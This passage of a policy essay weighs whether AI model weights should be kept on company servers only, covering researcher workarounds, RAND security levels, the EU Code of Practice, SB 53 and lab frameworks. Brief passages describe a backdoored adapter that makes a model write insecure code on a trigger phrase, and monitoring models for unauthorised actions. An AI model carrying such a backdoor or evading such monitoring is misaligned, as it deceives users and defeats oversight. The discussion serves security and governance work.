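The counts don't measure how common these practices were. The participants were volunteers who answered a company newsletter, and the interviewers did not press them to admit to breaking rules, so the count of 12 people with local copies may be too low. The study also covers only one company. *Comply or die is dead*, which analysed 126 interviews, came from the same project, so it is not independent confirmation.

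More recent work is consistent with this. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports a discussion in which software supply-chain security practitioners gave their opinion that developers are more likely to adopt security practices that fit their existing workflow. It did not measure what developers do. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) examines unapproved technology in educational institutions. It cites earlier corporate studies in which employees kept using unapproved tools despite knowing the risks, and suggests that the exploratory culture of education may encourage the same behavior.

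None of these studies covers an AI laboratory. AI researchers differ from most of the people interviewed in at least two ways. They write software for a living, which makes workarounds easier, and their employers tell them that the files are extremely valuable, which should make them more careful. Arenas and colleagues assumed that their own users, mostly academics, were technically skilled enough to get round controls casually and independent enough to ignore policies they disliked.

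### Five causes for people who handle weights

**Slow remote tools.** The closest parallel is an employee in the 2014 study who described moving large files to a laptop because the network was slow, working on them there, and moving them back at the end of the day. A researcher has the same incentive if the model is small. If a remote notebook adds three seconds to each command, a researcher who runs 400 commands a day loses 20 minutes. Copying a 4 GB model over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes 32 seconds, which she would recover after 11 commands. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would take nearly four and a half hours to copy, and her laptop couldn't run it. Researchers with slow tools are therefore most likely to copy small models and reduced versions, which are also the easiest to steal.

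Checkpoints quickly fill storage quotas designed for documents. One resumable checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 80 GB, so a 25 GB quota can't hold one. If the disk is full when a training run is about to save its results at night, the researcher has to delete something, lose the run or find space elsewhere. Limits on outgoing data create similar pressure near the end of the month. A researcher who has used up her allowance may ask a colleague to send the results out for her, and then the records no longer show who took what.

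**Blocked packages.** Research code depends on many small software packages, and a secure server may lack one or have the wrong version. Iveson and Deary had to submit ten forms to get the packages they needed. In the 2014 study, an employee carried two company laptops because the locked-down one blocked software the job required. An AI researcher in this position may move the model to a machine where the package already works, because that is quicker than getting the package onto the server.

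**Waits for approval.** *ReLEAF* (2026), a proposal for sharing education data, says that access to traditional secure research environments often takes months, and that researchers can find it hard to state their purpose and analysis plan before they have seen the data. Someone debugging a model has this problem too, because she doesn't know which activations to ask for until she has looked at some. A participant in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues described a new team member who got access to the systems about four months late, when he was about to leave. He had used other people's logins until then.

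A university researcher working with an AI company may have no account on its servers. Creating one can require a contract, a security check and a managed laptop, whereas a colleague inside the company can share a file in minutes. These copies are particularly hard to deal with because the company can't scan the collaborator's machine. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from copies that the companies had knowingly sent out, but if an unofficial copy leaked, the company wouldn't know whom to ask about it.

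A research team's attitude to security also matters. In the 2014 study, 57 participants said they learned about security from their manager or colleagues, and the three managers who took part had received no security training. If the head of a research team keeps checkpoints on a laptop, new members will probably assume this is allowed. They may also assume that a 35 MB adapter or a 4-bit version isn't sensitive, just as Adams and Sasse's participants underrated the sensitivity of commercial data.

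### What strict controls cost

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting the stricter security requirements it set after the July break-in at Hugging Face had taken substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These measures were meant to control what AI models do, not to stop staff from copying files. One of them, monitoring the models for unauthorised actions, alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used for the inference it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes the new protocols as a way to avoid losing control of models during training.

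The statement is good evidence that restricting a research environment can be expensive, especially when a company has to do it in a hurry. It is of little use for estimating the cost of keeping weights off laptops, because a company could ban local copies without monitoring every token its models produce or pausing a training run. OpenAI also didn't separate the cost of isolation from the cost of monitoring, or estimate how much time individual researchers lost.

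At SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop state agencies, the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their estimates of how useful, necessary and costly these measures would be varied widely. The rule against weights on local devices first appears at SL2, where the experts largely agreed, so RAND's report gives no sign that the rule was controversial.

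RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a model can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce the conflict because they let more people use a model without being able to copy it. If the interfaces are fast enough, they would also remove some reasons for workarounds.

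### Remedies

If researchers make unauthorised copies because approval is slow, approving requests faster should help. *ReLEAF* favours "semi-trusted" access, in which the organisation knows who the researcher is but doesn't review the research plan before work starts. Its own version limits researchers to certain algorithms and reviews what they take out. An AI company could similarly let any employee with a verified identity start work in a server notebook, and leave detailed review for exports. *ReLEAF* is designed to keep the wait short, but it doesn't show that researchers given quicker access make fewer unauthorised copies.

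It also matters whether a company provides a replacement before it blocks a tool. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* found that delays in supplying approved tools kept unapproved use going, and one participant's organisation expected to block an unapproved tool only after giving staff an official version. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in its July emergency. It first stopped some code execution, then fairly quickly restored a more limited route and reviewed the other workloads one at a time, giving priority to safety and alignment work. That may be the right order in an emergency, but a company planning a ban on local copies has time to build the replacement first.

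**Expiring exceptions.** A company could let the researcher with the paper deadline keep a 4-bit copy on a managed laptop for 14 days, so that it knows the copy exists and when it should be deleted. In the 2014 study, 19 participants worried about poor upkeep of access rights, such as former colleagues who still had a password. That is a good reason to make permissions expire automatically. But an expired permission doesn't delete the file, so someone has to check the laptop and its backups on the fifteenth day.

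**Blameless reporting.** A researcher who expects punishment is unlikely to mention a checkpoint in her personal account, which no scan can reach. Kirlappos and colleagues heard about many broken rules from people who had been promised that nobody would identify them or follow up, which is indirect evidence that employees will talk about workarounds when it is safe. The company also has to act on what it hears. Eight participants said that nothing was done about the security concerns they had raised.

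A promise not to punish should cover honest reports of workarounds and accidents. It shouldn't protect someone who lies about what they took, as Google says Ding did, or who refuses to delete it. The company may still need to cancel credentials and inspect devices after an honest report, and should say so in advance.

Researchers may keep fewer local copies if the remote workspace is easy to use. *Use Cases for High Performance Research Desktops* (2024) argues that a graphical desktop can greatly improve the usability of a secure environment. Indiana University used one to give researchers from several universities access to statistical software in a secure environment, and a similar setup would suit an AI company's outside collaborators. *Towards a trustworthy, secure and reliable enclave for machine learning* (2022) describes a hospital system in Essen, Germany, that separates research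 computing from patient care, so researchers can install the tools they want without putting the hospital's other systems at risk. Its developers report signs that research productivity is growing. Both accounts come from people describing systems they favour, and neither compares the number of local copies before and after the system was introduced.

*Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues more generally that people are much more likely to act securely when doing so is the default and acting insecurely takes more effort. For weights, this means the notebook a researcher opens by habit should run on the server, with enough storage and the usual packages already installed.

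The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence about causes. Kirlappos and colleagues proposed involving employees in the design of controls, training managers and measuring how much time security takes, but had not yet tested these ideas. An AI company could run a test fairly cheaply by giving half its research teams a faster workspace and quicker approvals, scanning everyone's managed laptops before and after, and comparing how the number of local checkpoints changed in each group. The scans would miss personal accounts, so the company should also run an anonymous survey.

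Fewer workarounds would also make theft easier to detect. In the earlier DLP example, 200 transfers of weights went to unapproved places each week, and a 10% false-alarm rate produced 20 false alerts. If half of those transfers were workarounds that a better server would prevent, false alerts would fall to about 10.

### Rules that have to hold

Some rules slow researchers down however well a company implements them, and the company can't drop every rule that researchers find annoying. Arenas and colleagues accept that almost every improvement in security makes systems somewhat harder to use. They even recommend inconvenient barriers that a skilled person could get past, because these discourage casual copying.

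The costs also look different to a researcher and to the company. Suppose 100 researchers each keep a local copy of the same model, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of reaching an outsider within a year. Each researcher can reasonably regard a 1% risk as small compared with a missed deadline. The company's chance of losing the model is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

UK Biobank had this problem on a larger scale. Until late 2024, it let researchers download data to their own systems under contracts that required them to keep it secure. According to Tech Digest's *UK Biobank health data on sale in China, UK government confirms* (2026), the data offered on Alibaba came from a legitimate download by researchers at three accredited institutions. The technology minister said that thousands of Chinese researchers had used the data safely since 2012. That may well be true, but it took only a few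 dishonest users to put the data up for sale. UK Biobank then temporarily suspended its research platform, strictly limited the size of exported files and started checking for suspicious activity every day. It could have imposed the limits earlier, but they would have inconvenienced many honest researchers for no visible benefit at the time.

At SL4, RAND wants companies to put leak prevention ahead of other organisational goals and to give the security team the power to refuse compromises. That makes sense for weights a state might try to steal, because nobody can recall a stolen model, but it would be excessive for a fine-tune that adds little to a public model. Arenas and colleagues warn that treating data as more sensitive than it is encourages workarounds, which put the data at greater risk.

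Kirlappos and colleagues thought that strict technical enforcement, with controls the company refuses to change, might prevent workarounds but would also make employees resentful and less cooperative. The compliance budget is a reason to keep such rules few and, as a summary of the work by Beautement and colleagues recommends, to use employees' patience where it matters most. A company could ban local copies of unreleased frontier models and hazardous checkpoints without exception, allow short-term copies of less sensitive models, and leave public ones unrestricted. When it refuses a local copy to a researcher with a paper due in two days, it can still move her job to the front of the cluster's queue.

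## The case for keeping weights on servers only

Under a server-only rule, researchers may work on a model's weights but may store them only on servers the company controls. Several documents contain versions of this rule that differ in which copies they forbid and who must follow them, so an argument for one version may not support another.

### RAND's versions

RAND doesn't ask organisations to keep weights on servers only at SL1. It trusts employees to keep sensitive data on the organisation's own devices and systems, which allows a checkpoint on a work laptop.

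At SL2, companies store weights only on servers with built-in access control and encryption, not on local devices such as laptops. RAND adds that nobody may copy the weights into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", which seems to rule out a scratch folder on a server too. RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies on other internal servers, but each copy has to meet the SL2 requirements. The company must either prevent noncompliant copies or regularly search its network for them.

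At SL3, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production. Researchers can't make another copy at will, and RAND would limit the ability to make one to at most 20 people.

The wording matters a great deal in the earlier example, where a month's work on one fine-tuned model left eleven stray copies:

| Version of the rule | Stray copies it forbids |
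|---|---|
| SL1: sensitive data stays on company systems | 1 (Google Drive) |
| SL2, read narrowly: no local devices | 2 (also the laptop) |
| SL2, read broadly: no arbitrary files either | 10 (also the six on the development machine, OneDrive and the backup) |
| SL3: no extra copies by researchers | 11 (also the experiment tracker) |

The broad reading of SL2 fits RAND's reasoning better. RAND wants all copies kept on a limited number of monitored systems because many other controls depend on knowing where the weights are. A company that bans only laptop copies would still have six unguarded checkpoints on one development machine.

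No one has to follow RAND's levels, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its recommendations for research environments mainly cover work on large trained models, not research on smaller ones, and RAND excludes any model whose weights are not critical to secure.

### Laws and company frameworks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

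A company that signs the Code agrees to keep a secure registry of every device and location where it stores the weights of an unreleased model. It also agrees to control access to all those devices and to set up alerts for any copying to unmanaged devices. It encrypts stored weights, keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the weights only into non-persistent memory.

The Code therefore doesn't ban laptops. An encrypted, registered copy on a managed laptop appears to comply, although a laptop that hibernates with the model loaded would probably violate the memory condition. In the earlier example, the company would have had to register all eleven stray copies, and an alert should have sounded when the model was moved to Google Colab.

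Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and that the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Signatories may replace a listed security measure with another that meets the same objective, and phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download.

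California's SB 53 is binding, but it lets companies choose their security practices. According to BillTrack50, developers of frontier models with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". A company could satisfy this requirement with or without a ban on laptop copies. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, so the duty begins before release.

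SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promised in its framework to keep weights off laptops, a forgotten checkpoint in a researcher's cache could put the company in breach of the law. That gives companies a reason to describe their security in general terms.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. OpenAI also limits the rate of access to the weights and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic by default. The list doesn't mention laptops, but OpenAI says it is incomplete.

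The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for some dangerous capabilities to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Meeting SL2 in full requires keeping weights off laptops, so the framework included that rule by reference.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In 2025, the policy defined its security standard mainly by the attackers it was meant to stop, which led to a dispute about which insiders the standard covered.

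### The argument

The case for a server-only rule has five premises:

1. A copy on a laptop or other endpoint is easier to steal than one on a guarded server.
2. The copy is enough to run the model.
3. Losing it does serious harm that nobody can undo.
4. Researchers can do their work without local copies at an acceptable cost.
5. The company can enforce the rule.

The first three premises explain why a local copy is dangerous, and the last two explain why a ban is worthwhile. The argument holds for a file only if all five are true of it, and some are true of far fewer files than others.

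### Laptops compared with servers

People take laptops to places where the company can't protect them. RAND lists burglary at an employee's home, theft in public, access in a hotel room and inspection at an airport. It cites news reports that the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, may have been copied during a state visit to China in late 2007. Disk encryption helps, but an attacker can film the owner typing the password or copy the contents of the laptop's memory, which is usually unencrypted.

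Once a researcher copies a weight file from a server that meets SL2 to her laptop, the server's protections no longer cover that copy. The server is in a guarded building. To reach the weights on it, she needs a hardware security key, a small device that proves she is present, and she has to use it again if more than about a minute has passed since the last time. The system also records what she does in a log that nobody can edit.

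The main objection to the first premise is that a thief who breaks into the laptop can steal credentials and use them to reach the server. In the earlier example, removing a stray copy from a laptop reduced the chance of losing the weights only from 20.8% to 10.9%, because half of the break-ins also gave the thief working access to the server. Hardware keys could reduce that share from half to, say, a tenth, but not to zero, because malware can wait until the researcher logs in.

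| | Copy on the laptop | No copy on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Half of break-ins give access to the server | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| A tenth of break-ins give access to the server | 20.8% | 3.0% |

Hardware keys make no difference while a copy of the weights is on the laptop, because a thief can take the file directly. Once the copy is removed, the keys cut the risk by more than two thirds. The objection therefore shows that credentials need protection in addition to a ban on local copies, but it is a weak case for allowing the copies.

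The premise also depends on how secure the server is. A computer with two GPUs under someone's desk may be easier to steal from than an encrypted laptop, and moving a checkpoint there to comply with the rule would gain nothing. SL2 avoids this problem by setting conditions for the server as well as banning weights from laptops.

### What a stolen copy is worth

The second premise is true of most files people would call a model, including good 4-bit versions. It is false for an encrypted checkpoint without its key, a single shard of a large model, or an adapter whose base model is secret. A thief may also get less from a bare checkpoint than customers get from the finished product, which can include search and other tools the company stores separately. These exceptions are narrow, and several no longer apply once the thief finds a second file.

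The third premise is much weaker as a general claim, because most checkpoints are worth little to a thief. A training run may save twenty checkpoints when the researcher wants only one, and many others come from failed experiments or small changes to public models.

A valuable checkpoint becomes less valuable over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap held, a thief who took a leading closed model on the day of its release would have about four months before the public could download an equally capable one, and a thief who found it on a laptop three months later would have about one month. The company can never get the file back, but the extra harm it makes possible may not last long.

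The four-month estimate is for general ability, and open models may lag further behind in a particular dangerous skill. The gap would also grow if developers stopped publishing their best open models. A thief who stole an unreleased model would get a longer lead, since it may be months ahead of anything its developer sells. Even four months of unrestricted use could do serious damage if the model were good at, say, breaking into computer networks.

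Defenders of the rule can reply that some research checkpoints are hazardous regardless of what open models can do. This is only partly convincing, because a helpful-only version of a frontier model is dangerous mainly because of the frontier model's abilities. Removing a model's refusals is fairly easy, so a thief who stole the ordinary version could soon have much the same thing, and so could anyone once an open model caught up.

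The reply works better for a model with a backdoor, which is dangerous because people use it believing it is sound, even if a more capable open model exists. The reply also works for a model trained on dangerous material that the public doesn't have. The third premise is therefore true of unreleased frontier models and a few special-purpose ones, but probably false of most files on researchers' machines.

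### Research without local copies

Researchers can do interpretability work without keeping weights on their laptops. At RAND's SL2, a researcher can open a notebook on a server, load the full weights and run any interpretability software she likes, so a ban on laptop copies only makes her work less convenient. People who cite interpretability as a counterexample to the fourth premise, as is usual because it depends on access to a model's internals, are confusing SL2 with SL3. RAND doesn't stop her from reading the weights directly until SL3. Popular interpretability software breaks that rule, so she may be unable to use it there.

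The EU Code requires signatories to give their evaluation teams suitable access to a model, which may include activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only one. Signatories must also consider the security risks of this access and protect against them. These provisions do not require evaluators to have their own copies of the model.

How much time researchers lose to a servers-only rule depends mostly on how good the remote workspace is. If a slow one wastes 20 minutes a day for each of 100 researchers, they lose 33 hours a day in total, or the working time of about four people. A company might accept this to protect a frontier model, but it would be a lot of time to lose to keep copies of public models off laptops. If a faster workspace cut the delay to 2 minutes, the loss would be less than half of one person's time.

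Higher levels of security impose greater burdens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern for secret training methods. The two lowest levels largely extend established business practice, while the highest could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and remote work. Showing that the burdens of SL2 are acceptable therefore isn't enough to show that those of SL4 are.

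Small academic groups are a better counterexample to a server-only rule than interpretability research is. A company with a cluster can move a researcher's work onto it, but a doctoral student may have only a workstation with a single GPU and no central server. The rule would require her to rent computers by the hour and learn to secure them.

Whether a researcher needs to keep weights only on servers depends on which models she studies. If she uses public models, there is nothing to protect. If she makes private versions of them, a leak would usually do little harm, and an encrypted workstation in a locked room may be enough. If an AI company lets her study a secret model, the company can provide the server, as it would for its own staff. The hardest case is a group that builds hazardous models but can't afford a secure system. The EU Code allows simplified compliance for small companies,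 but that wouldn't make a hazardous model on a student's workstation any safer.

### Enforcement

At SL2, a company can meet RAND's requirement by searching for forbidden copies after researchers have made them. This can greatly reduce how long each copy exists. In the earlier example, 100 researchers each kept a local copy with a 1% chance a year of reaching an outsider, and the company had a 63% chance of losing the model. If the company scans every laptop weekly and deletes the copies it finds, each copy lasts three and a half days on average, and the chance of loss falls to about 1%.

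That figure assumes that the scan finds every copy, the daily risk is constant and nobody makes a second copy. If every researcher made a new copy each week, the chance of loss would still be about 39%. Searches work well against forgotten files but poorly against files that people keep needing. When people keep needing a file, the company has to find out why the server isn't meeting that need.

Scans also can't reach personal accounts or private computers, which a determined insider will use, as Ding did. He was already breaking rules, so a ban on local copies probably wouldn't have stopped him.

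RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop insiders, so at that level the servers-only rule has to work only on people who aren't trying to evade it. It may still help catch people who do try, because a checkpoint on a laptop is more suspicious when nobody else has one.

At SL3, where RAND includes insiders among the threats, the servers-only rule needs a good deal of support from other measures. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and training all staff to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but in most cases there was apparently nothing to report. RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server to attract thieves,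 though many of its experts thought such traps ineffective.

Companies also have to decide which insiders they are trying to stop. Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude both insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", who had or could request access to systems that process model weights.

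Later in 2025, a critic argued in an online discussion that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and executives there could in principle order staff to take the weights. The critic doubted that Anthropic could keep its promise if people at these companies counted as outsiders. The policy excluded insiders, but counting them as insiders would mean that the exclusion covered perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. The critic agreed that such a theft was unlikely.

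Anthropic staff replied that the ASL-3 protections applied everywhere its models ran, including on its cloud partners' systems. One said that theft ordered by a partner's executives was outside the policy's scope. He had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and he didn't know why the footnote referred to systems instead. He thought the policy covered people who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The critic still thought most readers would understand the policy differently.

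The replies are informed but give no details an outsider could check, and Anthropic had security reasons for withholding some details. Whichever reading is right, a company can meet a standard like this one and still be unable to stop its researchers with authorised access from stealing a model.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reads the new version as requiring protection against insiders. On his reading, it also recommends that the industry protect models even from its own chief executives, and refers to RAND's SL4.

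### Rules graded by hazard

The main alternative is to set the rule for each checkpoint according to the harm it could do. Many companies already treat whole models this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls for "proportional" risk governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the "if-then" commitments behind the original policy, under which stricter safeguards against misuse and weight theft apply if a model passes a certain capability level, for example in biology. RAND also expects that companies may one day match its measures to each model's assessed risk.

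A graded rule would extend this to every file a researcher saves, from a ban on local copies of hazardous files to no restriction on harmless ones.

Supporters of a graded rule can argue that it protects dangerous files better than a uniform rule does. Researchers have limited patience for security, and a rule that mostly protects worthless files exhausts it. Suppose a company's researchers save 1,000 checkpoints a week, of which 10 are hazardous. Under a uniform rule, they stop respecting the restriction and copy 10% of all files to their laptops, including one hazardous file a week. Under a graded rule, they copy half of the files marked harmless but only 1% of those marked hazardous. If the labels are always right, a hazardous file reaches a laptop about once every ten weeks.

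The labels won't always be right. If the company wrongly marks a share *m* of the hazardous files as harmless, then

hazardous files copied each week = 10 × [0.5*m* + 0.01(1 − *m*)] = 0.1 + 4.9*m*

The graded rule does better than the uniform one when *m* is below about 18%. These numbers are invented, and no one seems to have measured the real ones, but the example shows that the two sides disagree about how much more carefully people treat a file when the warning on it is rare, and about how often the company fails to recognise a dangerous file.

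The second of these is a serious problem, because the company often doesn't know how hazardous a checkpoint is when the training software saves it. The European Commission's chapter suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days to test a model properly for most of the risks it covers. No company could evaluate every checkpoint that way, so companies test selected checkpoints and infer how hazardous the others are.

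Later tests can also change the assessment of a checkpoint's risk. OpenAI treats the result of a single evaluation as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may reveal more capabilities. A checkpoint that looked harmless in March could turn out to be dangerous in June, when ten people might have it on their laptops. The company could change the checkpoint's label, but it would also have to find those copies.

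The usual approach is to treat a file as hazardous until someone has assessed it. RAND suggests the same default for whole models that might be risky. The training software could label most files automatically by giving each new checkpoint the label of the model it came from. Anything derived from a secret frontier model would stay on the server. A fine-tune of a public model would start with no restrictions, unless the researcher had trained it to misbehave or used dangerous data.

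Safety researchers are most likely to know that a file is hazardous when they made it so on purpose, for example by training a backdoor into a model. Inherited labels would miss a model that picks up a harmful behaviour by accident. They would also restrict some harmless files, such as an early checkpoint of a frontier model that can barely form a sentence. Researchers need a quick way to get such labels lowered, or they will come to treat the graded rule like a uniform one.

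### Four files

The table compares the two approaches on four files a researcher might want on her laptop. RAND's version of the server-only rule has its own column because of its exclusions.

| File | Server-only rule, taken literally | RAND's version | Rule graded by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model with 8 billion parameters | Server only | Laptop allowed | Laptop allowed |
| A toy model | Server only | Laptop allowed | Laptop allowed |
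| An unreleased frontier checkpoint | Server only | Server only | Server only |
| An adapter trained to misbehave | Server only | Unclear | Depends on what it adds |

Anyone can download the public model, so banning it from laptops protects nothing. A ban would also fill the company's scan results with files that don't matter. The security team does need a way to distinguish the public model from a private fine-tune with the same architecture, for example by comparing the file's hash with the published one.

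Suppose a toy model has a million parameters, takes up 4 MB and can only add two-digit numbers. Its weights are useless to a thief, but the researcher should still check the folder for code that needs protection, because she may have used the model to test a secret training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a few lines of code can be enough to reveal such a method.

All five premises apply to the frontier checkpoint, and both rules keep it on the server. The ban causes little inconvenience, because a model of several terabytes won't run on a laptop anyway. A researcher is more likely to want a small part of it, or a smaller model trained from it. The part should stay on the server too, because someone could combine it with other parts. The smaller model should stay there until someone has tested what it can do.

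A 35 MB adapter could make a public model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A server-only rule, taken literally, forbids keeping a local copy of the adapter, but most technical controls would miss a file this small. The EU Code's security commitment probably doesn't apply, because its exemption depends on how capable a model is, not on what it has been trained to do. If the public base model is weaker than the best open model, the backdoored version will normally be weaker too.

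A graded rule requires someone to judge what new abilities the adapter would give a thief. If the training recipe is public and the base model is weak, it may give him very few, and a labelled copy on a managed laptop would be reasonable. If the adapter gives a strong open model a rare and dangerous skill, it should stay on the server, whatever its size.
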